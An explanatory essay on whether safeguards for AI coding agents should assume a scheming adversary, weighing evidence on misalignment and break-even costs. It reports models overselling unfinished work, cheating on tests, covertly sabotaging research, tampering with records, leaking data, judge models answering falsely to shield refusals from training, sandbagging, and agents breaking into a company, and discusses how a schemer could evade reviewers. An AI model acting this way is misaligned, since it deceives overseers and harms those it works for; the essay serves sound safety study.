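# Should AI safeguards be designed for a strategic adversary if most misalignment is mild?

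## What does it mean to design safeguards for the worst case?

Safeguards are any measures that developers of large AI models use to prevent or limit harm from them, such as testing, monitoring, limits on access, further training, or delay. Some safeguards address people who would misuse a model. Others address misalignment, which is a model's own tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. Misalignment can be mild, such as a model leaving a job half done and reporting it finished. In principle, it could also be serious, such as a model working for months toward some aim of its own while hiding the fact. Ordinary engineering does a lot to prevent the mild kind but perhaps not much to prevent the serious kind, and developers usually have to choose safeguards before they know which kind they face.

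Suppose a company wants to run a capable coding agent on its own systems. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a code base, edit files, run commands and check the results, often for long stretches with nobody watching. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in an April 2026 risk update, for example, that its own staff used one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, heavily for coding and data generation. The permissions that make an agent useful would also let it do damage. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic makes this point about AI companies, where an agent that can edit code, run experiments and write to researchers may also have the opportunity to interfere with the research.

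The company has test results and a pile of logs. It has no direct way of looking up the agent's motives.

### Four things that could be wrong with the agent

Suppose the company asks the agent for the same small repair ten times. Seven runs go well, but the agent calls a nonexistent function in one, edits the wrong configuration file in another, and misreads the request in the last. These are *incoherent failures*, errors that vary from run to run and serve no consistent goal. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno puts these errors at the near end of a spectrum and treats them as failures of reliability. He adds that they can still cause serious harm.

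An agent with *mild misalignment* errs in a consistent direction, such as overselling its work or cheating on a task, but has no lasting plan against human oversight. Ryan Greenblatt gives an example in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). For a small research project, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published result and try some variations. The model often skipped substantial parts without saying so. It tended to skip the harder parts, where a failure was more likely, so this does not look like random error. But when Greenblatt asked such a model outright whether it had completed the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. He suspects that training rewarded work that looked finished, and he does not think the behaviour reflects coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage.

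A *fitness-seeking* agent aims to score well, earn reward or win deployment, rather than to do what its developers intended. If its code didn't work, such an agent might find and exploit a bug that lets it overwrite its own score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes this from rote tricks, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty test cases, because a fitness-seeker pursues one goal across tasks. A fitness-seeker that cares only about reward on the current task would probably give itself away early, since it would take the reward even when doing so exposed its motive, whereas one that cares about staying in use would hide its motive.

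That last kind is already close to a *strategic adversary*, a misaligned model that plans against its safeguards and hides this (also called a scheming model, or schemer). According to *Fitness-Seekers*, the difference is mostly the time horizon. The agent that wants to stay in use cares about the current round of selection, while a schemer wants influence to achieve something much further off. In the company's case, a schemer might do careful work for months and then leave a deliberate flaw in the monitoring software for its successor. The closest experimental evidence comes from a fictional research project that Anthropic set up, in which a model secretly altered the work instead of refusing or raising a concern. One covert act in a simulation doesn't establish that a model has a lasting plan, and Musheno writes that no study has yet demonstrated durable objectives of this kind in deployed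 frontier models.

The four overlap. Say an engineer finds that a safety check is missing from a deployment script. It could be a slip, a shortcut that the agent left out of its report, a change that happened to raise a score, or an opening that the agent made on purpose. One log entry will rarely be enough to tell which. There may not always be a single answer, either. *Fitness-Seekers* describes its own categories as idealised and predicts that real motives will be mixed, possibly with a little long-term ambition alongside the wish for a good score. Greenblatt thinks the behaviour he sees resembles fitness-seeking but comes largely from a jumble of habits that did well in training.

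### Capability, propensity and three ways to choose

A model's *capability* is what it can do if it tries, and its *propensity* for a behaviour is how often it behaves that way when it has the chance. The two need separate measurements.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests how inclined AI agents are to use harmful tools. Each scenario gives an agent a task and two tools that would complete it equally well, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The safe tool then returns errors, and the experimenters add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Because either tool would do the job, the choice reflects the agent's inclination rather than its skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure on the benchmark's measure of the tendency to take the harmful path. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised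 the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, with the warnings unchanged.

The figures come from 2025 models whose safe route always failed, so they don't describe how models behave in ordinary work. They do suggest that a model's propensities vary with its circumstances, sometimes a lot.

A model's propensity for harm also seems hard to infer from its capability. *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, planted cues that helped with the user's task and distractors, which were instructions the user had never given, in the agents' working environment. GPT-5.5 had the highest task capability in the comparison but was comparatively poor at sticking to the user's task, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 did nearly as well at sticking to the task as it did on capability. In one task the study examines closely, three frontier agents all used the helpful cue, but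 only Opus 4.7 ignored the distractor. Sehwag and colleagues likewise found that general capability was largely decoupled from the propensity for harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for AI models has providers examine propensities as well as capabilities, along with *affordances*, roughly the access and tools that a deployment gives the model.

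With these terms in hand, the company has three ways to choose its safeguards.

*Worst-case design* means choosing safeguards that would hold if the agent were a strategic adversary using all its capabilities. Designers assume the agent will sabotage whenever it would benefit, rather than estimating its propensity to do so, and ask what it could then get away with. In practice, this tends to lead to what Musheno calls containment: narrow tool permissions, human approval for consequential actions, audit logs, and isolation of the riskiest systems. It also means that the agent's reports about itself don't count as evidence of safety.

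*Expected-case design* fits the safeguards to the kinds of misalignment the company thinks are most likely. A company that expects overselling might write better tests, tell reviewers to look for skipped work, and ask the agent at the end of each job whether it really finished. Asking helps quite a lot with the model Greenblatt describes, but worst-case design can't rely on it because a schemer would lie.

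Under *model-specific design*, the company would set the assumed threat separately for each model, based on what it has measured of that model's capabilities and propensities. Anthropic makes judgements of this kind in its update on Claude Mythos Preview. It attributes no dangerous coherent goals to the model, but reports a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, active obfuscation. Such judgements can change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A developer that bases its safeguards on its estimates has to be ready to tighten those safeguards at short notice.

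### Every worst case has bounds

"Worst case" sounds like an assumption without an upper limit. It is worth seeing what happens if one takes it that way.

If the coding agent has hostile motives and unlimited ability, it can talk any reviewer into approving any change, escape from any isolated machine, and write code with a flaw that no inspection will find. Two reviewers are then no better than one, and a locked-down server is no better than an open one. Since every safeguard fails equally, the company has no basis for choosing among them and can only decline to run the agent. That may well be the right decision about some future system, but it doesn't help someone decide how to run this one.

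A usable worst case therefore assumes the worst about an adversary's motives but limits its abilities. Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) uses the example of a cryptographer who sensibly assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message. Cryptographers also assume that the eavesdropper's computing power is limited, which Shlegeris does not discuss. Public-key encryption relies on certain calculations being too slow for the eavesdropper to finish, so it would fail against unlimited computing power, but it is still a very good defence against the eavesdroppers who exist.

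Shlegeris himself limits his worst-case assumptions. He agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, that people facing an AI that works against them should look for systems they can strongly argue are infallible. But he gives less weight than Yudkowsky to the possibility that an AI still in training will discover new physics and use it to cross an airgap, the physical separation between a computer and any network. He would also drop his pessimistic assumptions if someone convinced him that they made the problem impossible to solve.

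For the coding agent, the company would have to write down its own assumptions. It might assume that the agent wants to do harm, knows the code base as well as any employee, finds ordinary software flaws quickly and has a fair idea of what the monitoring looks for. It might also assume that the agent cannot break standard encryption or reach a machine to which it has no connection. Each of these assumptions can be checked. If the agent finds connections that nobody knew about, the company would have to review every safeguard that relied on the agent being unable to reach those machines.

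Security engineers call such a list a threat model, and Sehwag and colleagues publish one for their benchmark. It identifies the agent as the source of harm, limits its powers to a predefined set, allows it to act only through the tools provided, and specifies what needs protection. It also assumes that the agent has no malice and aims only to complete its task. Someone designing for the worst case could keep most of this structure and replace the assumption about motive.

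The bound on an agent's ability comes partly from the company's own decisions, such as whether to give the agent the password to the payroll system. The rest has to be measured, and motive can affect the measurement because a strategic adversary has a reason to look weaker than it is. Musheno recounts an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model deliberately underperformed on a test of its knowledge. Sehwag and colleagues add that a model may gain capabilities rapidly through further training or new tools. The bound therefore needs some margin, and how much is a matter of judgement. Even reassuring conclusions about motive depend on a bound on capability. When Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had no dangerous coherent goals, it also had to judge that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

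### Believing the worst and preparing for it

Somebody at the company will object that the agent probably isn't scheming, because its faults look like sloppiness and nobody has found signs of a plan. Whether the wider evidence supports this is a separate question, but suppose it does.

Shlegeris gives several reasons for worst-case thinking in his post, along with a simpler division that Mary Phuong proposed to him. She separates the question of when to believe that things will go badly, because they will, from the question of when to focus on the worlds in which they do. The second question is about what to work on, and a person can choose to work on an outcome she considers unlikely.

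The case for tighter permissions can hold even if an AI agent probably isn't scheming. If everyone agrees that the chance is 2%, a colleague who wants tighter permissions can accept that number. Her claim is that if the agent is a schemer, it has access to systems where it could do lasting damage, and tighter permissions would prevent some of that damage. To answer her, an objector would have to argue that the damage would be small even then, that a schemer would get around the permissions anyway, or that they would slow down everyone's work by more than the protection is worth. Any of these might be true, but none follows from the 2% estimate.

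Shlegeris's cryptographer is in the same position as the colleague. Told that hardly anyone is spying on a given message, the cryptographer agrees, and carries on designing for the case where someone is, because a method that survives constant eavesdropping will also work when nobody is listening. (It is less clear that safeguards against a schemer cover sloppiness in the same way.)

Phuong's division also implies that designing for a strategic adversary gives a company no evidence that it has one. Its engineers would be wrong to start reading every careless patch as sabotage.

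The probability still matters to the second question. We can't prepare for everything that could conceivably go wrong, and some dangers are too remote to justify any preparation. The colleague may well win the argument if the chance of a schemer is one in fifty, but she would lose it if the chance were one in a billion, even though "probably isn't" fairly describes both.

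## How strong is the evidence that most misalignment is mild or incoherent?

People who think an AI agent probably isn't scheming tend to give one of two reasons. Some think its errors serve no goal, while others think they serve a small one, such as making unfinished work look finished. These claims partly compete, because strong evidence that a model's errors are mostly random is also evidence that they are not mostly attempts to oversell its work.

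### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The most direct attempt to measure incoherence comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same tasks over and over, at least 30 times in most experiments, and asked how much of the error repeated itself. Statisticians call the part that repeats *bias* and the scatter around it *variance*. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has bias, and one that gives a new reading every time you step on it has variance. The two add up to the total error:

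Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence is then the share of the error that comes from variance:

Incoherence = Variance ÷ Error

At 0, the model makes the same error every time. At 1, its errors have nothing in common.

Suppose three coding agents each attempt the same repair ten times, and each attempt is judged by a single software test. A failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, its error is *p*, its squared bias is *p*² and its variance is *p* − *p*².

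| Agent | Failures in ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Agent C is easily the most reliable of the three, and also the most incoherent. The measure describes what the errors look like when they happen and ignores how often they happen. For a whole set of tasks, Hägele's team add up the variances and divide by the summed errors. (For multiple-choice questions they use a related formula based on probabilities.)

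They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. These counted as frontier reasoning models in summer 2025, but newer models are now much more capable. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 repairs to real software projects, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

The clearest result is that errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across all the tasks and frontier models. Harder questions also tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues split the repeated attempts at each question at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

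Sonnet 4 showed this scatter on a safety question about being disconnected, switching between the two answers on almost every attempt, thirty times in all. The team chose this example because it was among the most variable in the set, so it isn't typical. Still, it is hard to infer a settled wish to survive from answers this inconsistent.

Model size had a less consistent effect. As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The team also trained small models, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. The larger ones reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey,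 people also judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent, but it had only 15 participants and covered everything from animals to corporations, so I don't expect it to change anyone's view much.

In a summary for a wider audience, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the plant melt down.

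### What the measure leaves out

Critics first objected to the word "incoherent". It usually describes an agent that cannot keep to a plan, but here it has the much narrower meaning of an agent whose errors differ between attempts. By this definition, a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A good poker player would count as rather incoherent for bluffing unpredictably, even though predictable bluffing loses money.

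The single-test version of the formula above also gives deliberate sabotage the same score as equally frequent random errors. An agent that deliberately spoils one repair in twenty has an incoherence of 0.95, and so does an agent that slips at random one time in twenty. A strategic adversary would have good reason to act rarely, and the less often it acted, the higher its incoherence score would be.

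The research team agreed that "coherence" had confused readers, since they had studied only whether errors are consistent across attempts, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what follows for superintelligent systems. They did not accept that the framework rules out schemers by assumption, because a schemer would keep steering towards the same unintended outcome and so would show up as bias. That seems right about a schemer that pursues its outcome during the measurement, but one that behaves well until the measurement is over would not produce those errors while being measured.

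The difficulty of the questions could also explain why longer attempts produce more scattered errors. Splitting the attempts at each question by length rules out the most obvious version of this explanation, but another remains. Some questions may have one wrong answer that a short argument can reach and several that only a long argument can reach. Wrong answers from long attempts would then scatter more because of how the question is built, whatever model was answering it. Nobody disputes the correlation itself, and it is enough for some purposes. A company that plans to give its agent longer jobs can expect more scattered errors whichever explanation is correct.

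Some critics went further and called the result trivial, on the grounds that harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes. I don't think this works as stated. (More mistakes do not raise the measure by themselves: Agent A makes the most mistakes in the table and scores zero.)

Another criticism is that the measure merges failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read at the start of a long session, fail to look up a fact that would have stopped it, or understand the situation and do the wrong thing anyway. Each of these failures can vary between runs and so can count as incoherence, but they call for different remedies. One proposed test is to repeat the relevant instruction just before the agent acts. If the failure disappears, the agent had probably lost track of the instruction.

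Hägele and colleagues also point out a limit of their study. A model can be biased because it departs from its training objective, or because that objective departs from what its developers wanted. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the second kind of bias hardly arose. They worry that this kind would come to dominate as models improve if developers specify the objective badly.

### Overselling has a direction

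Badly specified objectives may cause the overselling that Ryan Greenblatt describes in his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research. The research project with the skipped parts is only one of his examples.

In another, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a code base to a different way of running its tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they didn't run the new code, and the model presented the result as an "additive approach" that kept everything compatible. Another time, an AI reported that a job was done even though the setup script it had run returned errors. Greenblatt also had a model merge several attempts at improving a score, one of which blatantly cheated. The model told him about the cheating as soon as he asked, but it hadn't flagged it before then, and he wasted time on the merged version.

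Nearly all the errors make the work look better than it is. Random errors would sometimes understate the work's quality or report a success as a failure, yet Greenblatt says he virtually never sees a model volunteer that it may have done a poor job. Under the definitions above, this pattern is bias, so it counts against the view that misalignment is mostly noise, though it supports the view that misalignment is mostly mild.

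He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task with no clean automatic grading. But he warns that he uses models in an unusual way. He gives them difficult work that is hard to check, often in long runs with no human involved, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to see much less of this behaviour. His comparison between the two models is also uncertain, because his work changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out. He also says some of his examples could be incompetence.

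Greenblatt's essay is good evidence that a consistent, unambitious kind of misalignment exists, but weak evidence about how much of all misalignment it makes up. His way of using agents is unusual, but it may become more common if companies give their agents harder work and leave them alone for longer.

Some evidence goes beyond Greenblatt's own experience. Redwood Research notes that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as its best-aligned model so far, still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the specific problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will be virtually gone. But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to check, which would leave the remaining misalignment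 concentrated where people are least able to see it.

### Going looking for something worse

Greenblatt came across his examples while trying to get work done. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) set out to find serious failures. They wrote simulated deployments, tested models from six developers in them, and kept refining the scenarios that produced trouble. They then ran each resulting workplace scenario 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 sort the outcomes.

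In the fictional research project mentioned earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro overrode the team's decision in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 made one concealed change in 20 runs. The other ten models made no concealed changes in a combined 200 runs. Open defiance was far more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team each time.

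In a second scenario, the founder of a failing start-up wanted help hiding a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs, recognised the problem and refused in at least one, and in others warned the people he was misleading without telling him. This variation looks quite like the scatter that Hägele's team found on benchmarks.

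In a third, a model working inside an AI company came to believe that the company was misreporting a safety result. Leaks were rare here. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in 3 of 20 runs, six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did. These counts leave out cases where a model encouraged an employee to act instead, which the team could not reliably score automatically.

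The fourth case study is the hardest to explain as noise. Developers often use one model to judge another's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues showed judge models 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the Claude model had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always "no". When the prompt stated that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview falsely answered "yes" in 85.6% of its calls. When the prompt stated that a "yes" would have that consequence instead, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

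The transcripts were identical in both conditions, so the errors depended on the consequences, unlike random mistakes. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in only 11.1% of calls in the first condition, but the team had picked transcripts involving values that Claude models tend to defend, and they caution against using the gap to rank developers.

These cases fall somewhere between "mild" and "scheming", and I think they are the best reason not to treat those as the only two options. They go beyond sloppy or oversold work, because a model that conceals what it has done from its own team is acting against oversight. But they don't establish that the models had a lasting plan. The models mostly objected to something specific, usually on moral grounds, and acted on the objection within a single session.

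The high rates tell us little about ordinary use, because the team searched for scenarios that would go wrong and tuned them against particular models. The low rates aren't very reassuring, because a model with no incidents in 20 runs could still have a true rate of about 16%, by the same type of 95% interval that the team used for their charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test, so it is harder to infer from those runs how it would behave in real work.

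### A limited motive and a real break-in

An incident in July 2026 further complicates the word "mild". About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It concluded that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by wanting to steal the answers.

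Of the four kinds of misalignment, this comes closest to fitness-seeking. METR's reading of the motive doesn't require a long-term ambition or a grudge against humans, yet the agents still broke into a real company. A narrow, short-lived motive can lead to serious damage, particularly when hundreds of capable agents share it. So even if most misalignment has mild motives, most of the harm may not be mild.

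### What training might select for

The observations so far are about what models have done. Another approach is to reason about which motives training is likely to produce. One way to do this is with the *behavioural selection model*, which Redwood Research draws on.

Developers reward a model's outputs during training, which strengthens whatever motives led to those outputs. Suppose the grader for one of the coding agent's training tasks has a flaw, so that a certain kind of cheating earns full marks. A model that does what its developers intended won't cheat, and so misses those marks. A fitness-seeker will cheat to get them, and so will a schemer, because a high score protects its aims from being trained away. Training on this task therefore favours both of them over the well-behaved model.

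Next, the company looks at how its trained models behave in use and changes its training methods when customers complain. This second round of selection works against a model that keeps cheating in front of customers. A schemer does well in this round too, because behaving well in deployment gets it more trust and access, and the same incentive can get it through the first round.

This argument is worrying, but weaker than it may look. As Greenblatt says, schemers aren't the only models that pass both filters. A model might learn to cheat in settings that resemble training and behave well elsewhere, without any aim behind the difference. A well-behaved model can also pass if the graders have few flaws to exploit. Selection can only act on motives that arise in training, and the argument doesn't establish how often long-term ambitions do. Developers may also be able to keep a model that learns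 an exploit from learning to be deceptive as well. With *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable there. Greenblatt thinks this might help significantly, though with some downsides.

Other researchers expect alignment to come more or less by default, with ordinary training methods and a lot of competent work. They think models learn a fairly good idea of right and wrong from human text, and that later training pushes them towards the good side quite easily. As developers have applied more reinforcement learning, models have mostly become better at following what developers intend. These researchers also argue that current models are not good at hiding things in the reasoning they write before they answer, and that nobody has caught one plotting to take over. They therefore see little reason to expect a later model to suddenly start.

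The judging experiment gives fairly good support to the idea that bad behaviour often comes from unclear instructions, because clearer ones reduced it. A stricter definition of what counted as following the instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate of false answers from 85.6% to 6.7%. The model often declined to answer instead, which the rules allowed. But when Lynch and colleagues went back to the looser definition and added an explicit option to decline, Sonnet 4.6 still gave a false answer in 26.7% of calls.

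The argument from written reasoning is harder to settle. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning revealed an intention to act without the team noticing. This suggests that written reasoning can expose concealment when it occurs, but it also shows that a model can have covert intentions, even if this one was far from a takeover. Critics use a chess analogy to explain why a later model might start seeking power. A weak chess program doesn't steer towards favourable endgames because it can't recognise them. Once it can, it steers towards them without being given a new goal. Likewise, a model might not seek power until it can see how power would help with its task.

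I don't know how to weigh these two views against each other precisely, and few people have published numbers. One of the better-known estimates is from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose *Scheming AIs* (2023) put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. This was a personal judgement that predates nearly all the evidence in this section. Informal figures from the debate about alignment by default tend to be for other things, such as the chance that standard techniques will be enough (one participant guessed 40%) or the chance of a takeover (another said above 5%). None of these estimates is for a particular model that a company might deploy today.

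### Later models and hidden goals

Could better experiments of the same kind bring the estimates closer together? Somewhat, perhaps. There are two places where they run out.

One open question is whether findings about present models will hold for later ones. Hägele's team defend this extrapolation by pointing out that trends in small systems have often continued in much larger ones, and they trust measured trends more than thought experiments. Their critics reply that AI companies are working hard to build agents that can stick to a complicated task for days, and that such an agent has to be coherent in the everyday sense, whatever share of its error comes from variance. The team answer that companies are trying to reduce errors overall, without particularly trying to change what kind of errors remain. Both sides could be right, since an agent might make few errors, most of them scattered,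 and still be very good at pursuing a goal its developers never intended.

Each software task in Hägele and colleagues' experiments had a one-hour limit, so these tasks couldn't reveal a plan that takes months to carry out. Testing a model that isn't capable of such a plan also can't show whether a more capable successor would pursue one.

The other difficulty is that a schemer would try to hide. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, and that half of all schemers would have given themselves away by now. If the model has shown no signs of scheming, the chance drops to about 5%. But if she thinks only one schemer in ten would have given itself away, it drops only to about 9%. How much a clean record should reassure her therefore depends on how good she thinks schemers are at hiding. Stronger models would be better at it, so a clean record is less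 informative for them, even though they are the models developers most need information about.

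## When does a small chance of a strategic adversary justify the extra protection?

A company that cannot rule out scheming may put the chance at a few per cent, and another month of clean logs will barely change that estimate. It can still choose its safeguards sensibly, because it only has to judge whether the chance is high enough to justify the extra protection. That threshold depends mostly on how much damage a schemer could do.

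### The break-even chance

Suppose the company already has safeguards for mild misalignment and is deciding whether to pay for worst-case design as well. Five quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the agent is a strategic adversary
- *q*, the chance that it is only mildly misaligned
- *S*, the loss that worst-case design avoids if the agent is a strategic adversary
- *M*, the loss that it avoids if the agent is mildly misaligned
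- *C*, the extra cost of worst-case design, including delay and lost usefulness as well as money

*S* is usually less than the total damage a schemer would do, because no safeguard is perfect. If a schemer would do 5,000 units of damage under ordinary safeguards and 500 under worst-case design, *S* is 4,500.

Worst-case design pays when the losses it avoids, weighted by their chances, exceed its cost:

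pS + qM > C

Solving for *p* gives the break-even chance:

p\* = (C − qM) ÷ S

Suppose *C* is 20, *q* is 0.5 and *M* is 4. The average benefit in the mild case is then 2, so the strategic case must contribute the other 18 to break even. The break-even chance is 18 ÷ 4,500, or 0.4%, if *S* is 4,500, but rises to 18 ÷ 45, or 40%, if *S* is 45. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real agent.

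The colleague who wanted tighter permissions accepted that the chance of a schemer was 2%. At that chance, with *S* at 4,500, the extra protection avoids 92 units of loss on average and adds 20 of its own. With *S* at 45, it avoids only 2.9 and still adds 20, and even Joe Carlsmith's 25% wouldn't be high enough to justify it. So whether the chance is 2% or 25% may make no difference to the decision, because both figures are well above the break-even chance of 0.4% when *S* is 4,500 and well below the break-even chance of 40% when *S* is 45.

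The mild case has little effect on the break-even chance when *S* is large. If *M* were zero, the break-even chance would rise only from 0.4% to 0.44%. *M* could even be negative, if safeguards against a schemer made ordinary mistakes harder to catch. But if *qM* exceeded *C*, worst-case design would be justified even if schemers were impossible.

The company can also use a range for *p* instead of a single figure. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recommends break-even analysis when officials know a range but can't say which values within it are likely. A regulation that costs $100 million should go ahead if its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Likewise, a company that puts the chance of a schemer between 1% and 5% should buy the protection if the threshold is 0.4% and decline it if the threshold is 40%.

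Worst-case design also combines several protections, and the company can adopt some without the others. Suppose tighter permissions cost 5 and avoid 4,000 of the 4,500 units, while round-the-clock human review costs 15 and avoids the other 500. Leaving the mild case aside, the permissions break even when the chance of a schemer is 0.125%, and the review breaks even at 3%. At 1%, the whole package passes the test, but the company would do better to tighten the permissions and skip the review.

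### What makes the avoidable loss large

Some losses are permanent. If an agent posts its developer's trade secrets on a public site, deleting the page a day later won't help much. An overly strict permission does harm too, but the company can loosen it next week. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) borrows an idea from finance to deal with this asymmetry. He thinks regulators should buy an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later when they don't know how large or how likely it is. The company would be buying one if it gave a new agent narrow access for the first three months and kept the choice to widen it afterwards.

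Severity also affects how much evidence a developer needs before it skips a precaution. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a safety claim should need stronger evidence when the possible failure is worse and harder to reverse. He points to commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He doesn't propose that figure for AI, because AI safety has no comparable record of past failures to base one on. But his principle fits the formula, since a company can dismiss scheming on fairly thin evidence if its threshold is 40% but needs much stronger evidence if its threshold is 0.4%.

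*S* is also large because a company may run thousands of copies of the same model. Suppose a firm has 1,000 human employees, each with an independent 2% chance of being disloyal. It will almost certainly have some disloyal employees, about 20 of them, and about 980 others who might notice. If a company instead runs 1,000 copies of a model with a 2% chance of being a schemer, there is a 98% chance that none of the copies are schemers and a 2% chance that all of them are. The average number is 20 in both cases, but if the model is a schemer, there are no loyal copies to raise the alarm.

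A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from a copy of the same model. If three reviewers each miss one flaw in ten, independently, all three will miss a given flaw about once in a thousand. Three copies with the same blind spots will miss the same flaws, so all three will miss one in ten. Copies may not all act together, though. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 500 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents did not take part.

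### Can developers afford to fail and learn?

Some researchers who expect alignment to go well would say that 4,500 is far too high. They expect AI developers to learn from failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls, because they don't think any single new model will be powerful enough to put everything at stake. New models require a lot of capital, improve slowly during training, and have so far been only somewhat better than the ones before. A model that people trust can also help them check its slightly stronger successor, which can then help check the next one.

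In the example, this amounts to claiming that *S* is closer to 45. If the company could notice and repair 99% of the avoidable damage in time, *S* would fall from 4,500 to 45, and the break-even chance would rise from 0.4% to 40%.

Someone has to be very sure of this to use the higher threshold. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that *S* is 45 and a 10% chance that it is 4,500. Her average *S* is then about 490, which gives a break-even chance of about 3.7%. Although she largely accepts the argument from learning, her threshold is still much closer to the worried side's.

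Developers learn best from failures that people notice. People noticed overselling, cheating on tests and the break-in at Hugging Face, so developers can try to prevent a repeat. A schemer would try to hide its failures, and a company learns little from sabotage that it mistakes for an accident.

Critics of the bridge comparison worry most about models that work on AI safety research. Even without the power to take over anything, such a model could quietly sabotage the research meant to keep its successor in line. The successor would then have the same aims and greater abilities. Unlike an engineer who starts over after a bridge collapses, the developer would begin the next attempt with a worse problem than before and might not know it.

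People disagree about whether a trusted model can keep up with its successor partly because they measure progress in different units. Those who expect the gap to widen point out that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish has grown exponentially. Others reply that the same progress looks roughly linear on a chess-style rating scale, where a constant gap means a constant chance that the newer model beats the older one. The plan depends on how well one model can check another's work, which neither scale measures directly.

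So the argument from learning supports a low *S* for an agent that maintains a shopping website, where people will see most failures and can repair them, but it is much weaker for an agent that helps build its own successor.

### Several reasons to assume the worst

Uncertainty about *S* may lead people to assume the worst about everything. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris argues that people have several different reasons for doing this and often confuse them. One reason, which comes from cryptography, is to find a method that also works in easier cases. His other reasons affect different parts of the break-even calculation.

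An adversary searches for whatever the safeguards have missed. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people looking for hidden tricks in the actions that an unaligned AI proposes, and expects that the AI will probably come up with one they miss. Suppose there are 100 ways to damage the company's code and its reviewers would catch 95 of them. They would catch about 95% of the damage from an agent that errs at random, but none from a schemer that knows what they look for, because it would use one of the remaining five. *S* can therefore be close to zero even for a safeguard that catches nearly all random errors.

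For the same reason, Shlegeris rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a few of an AI's possible actions would be disastrous. He would accept a claim that nobody is searching for those actions, or that they are too hard for an adversary to find.

Training can also produce a misaligned model without anyone trying to cause it, because models with very different motives might all score well. If most of the models that training could produce are misaligned, the company will probably get a misaligned one, and if half are fine, it has an even chance of getting a good one.

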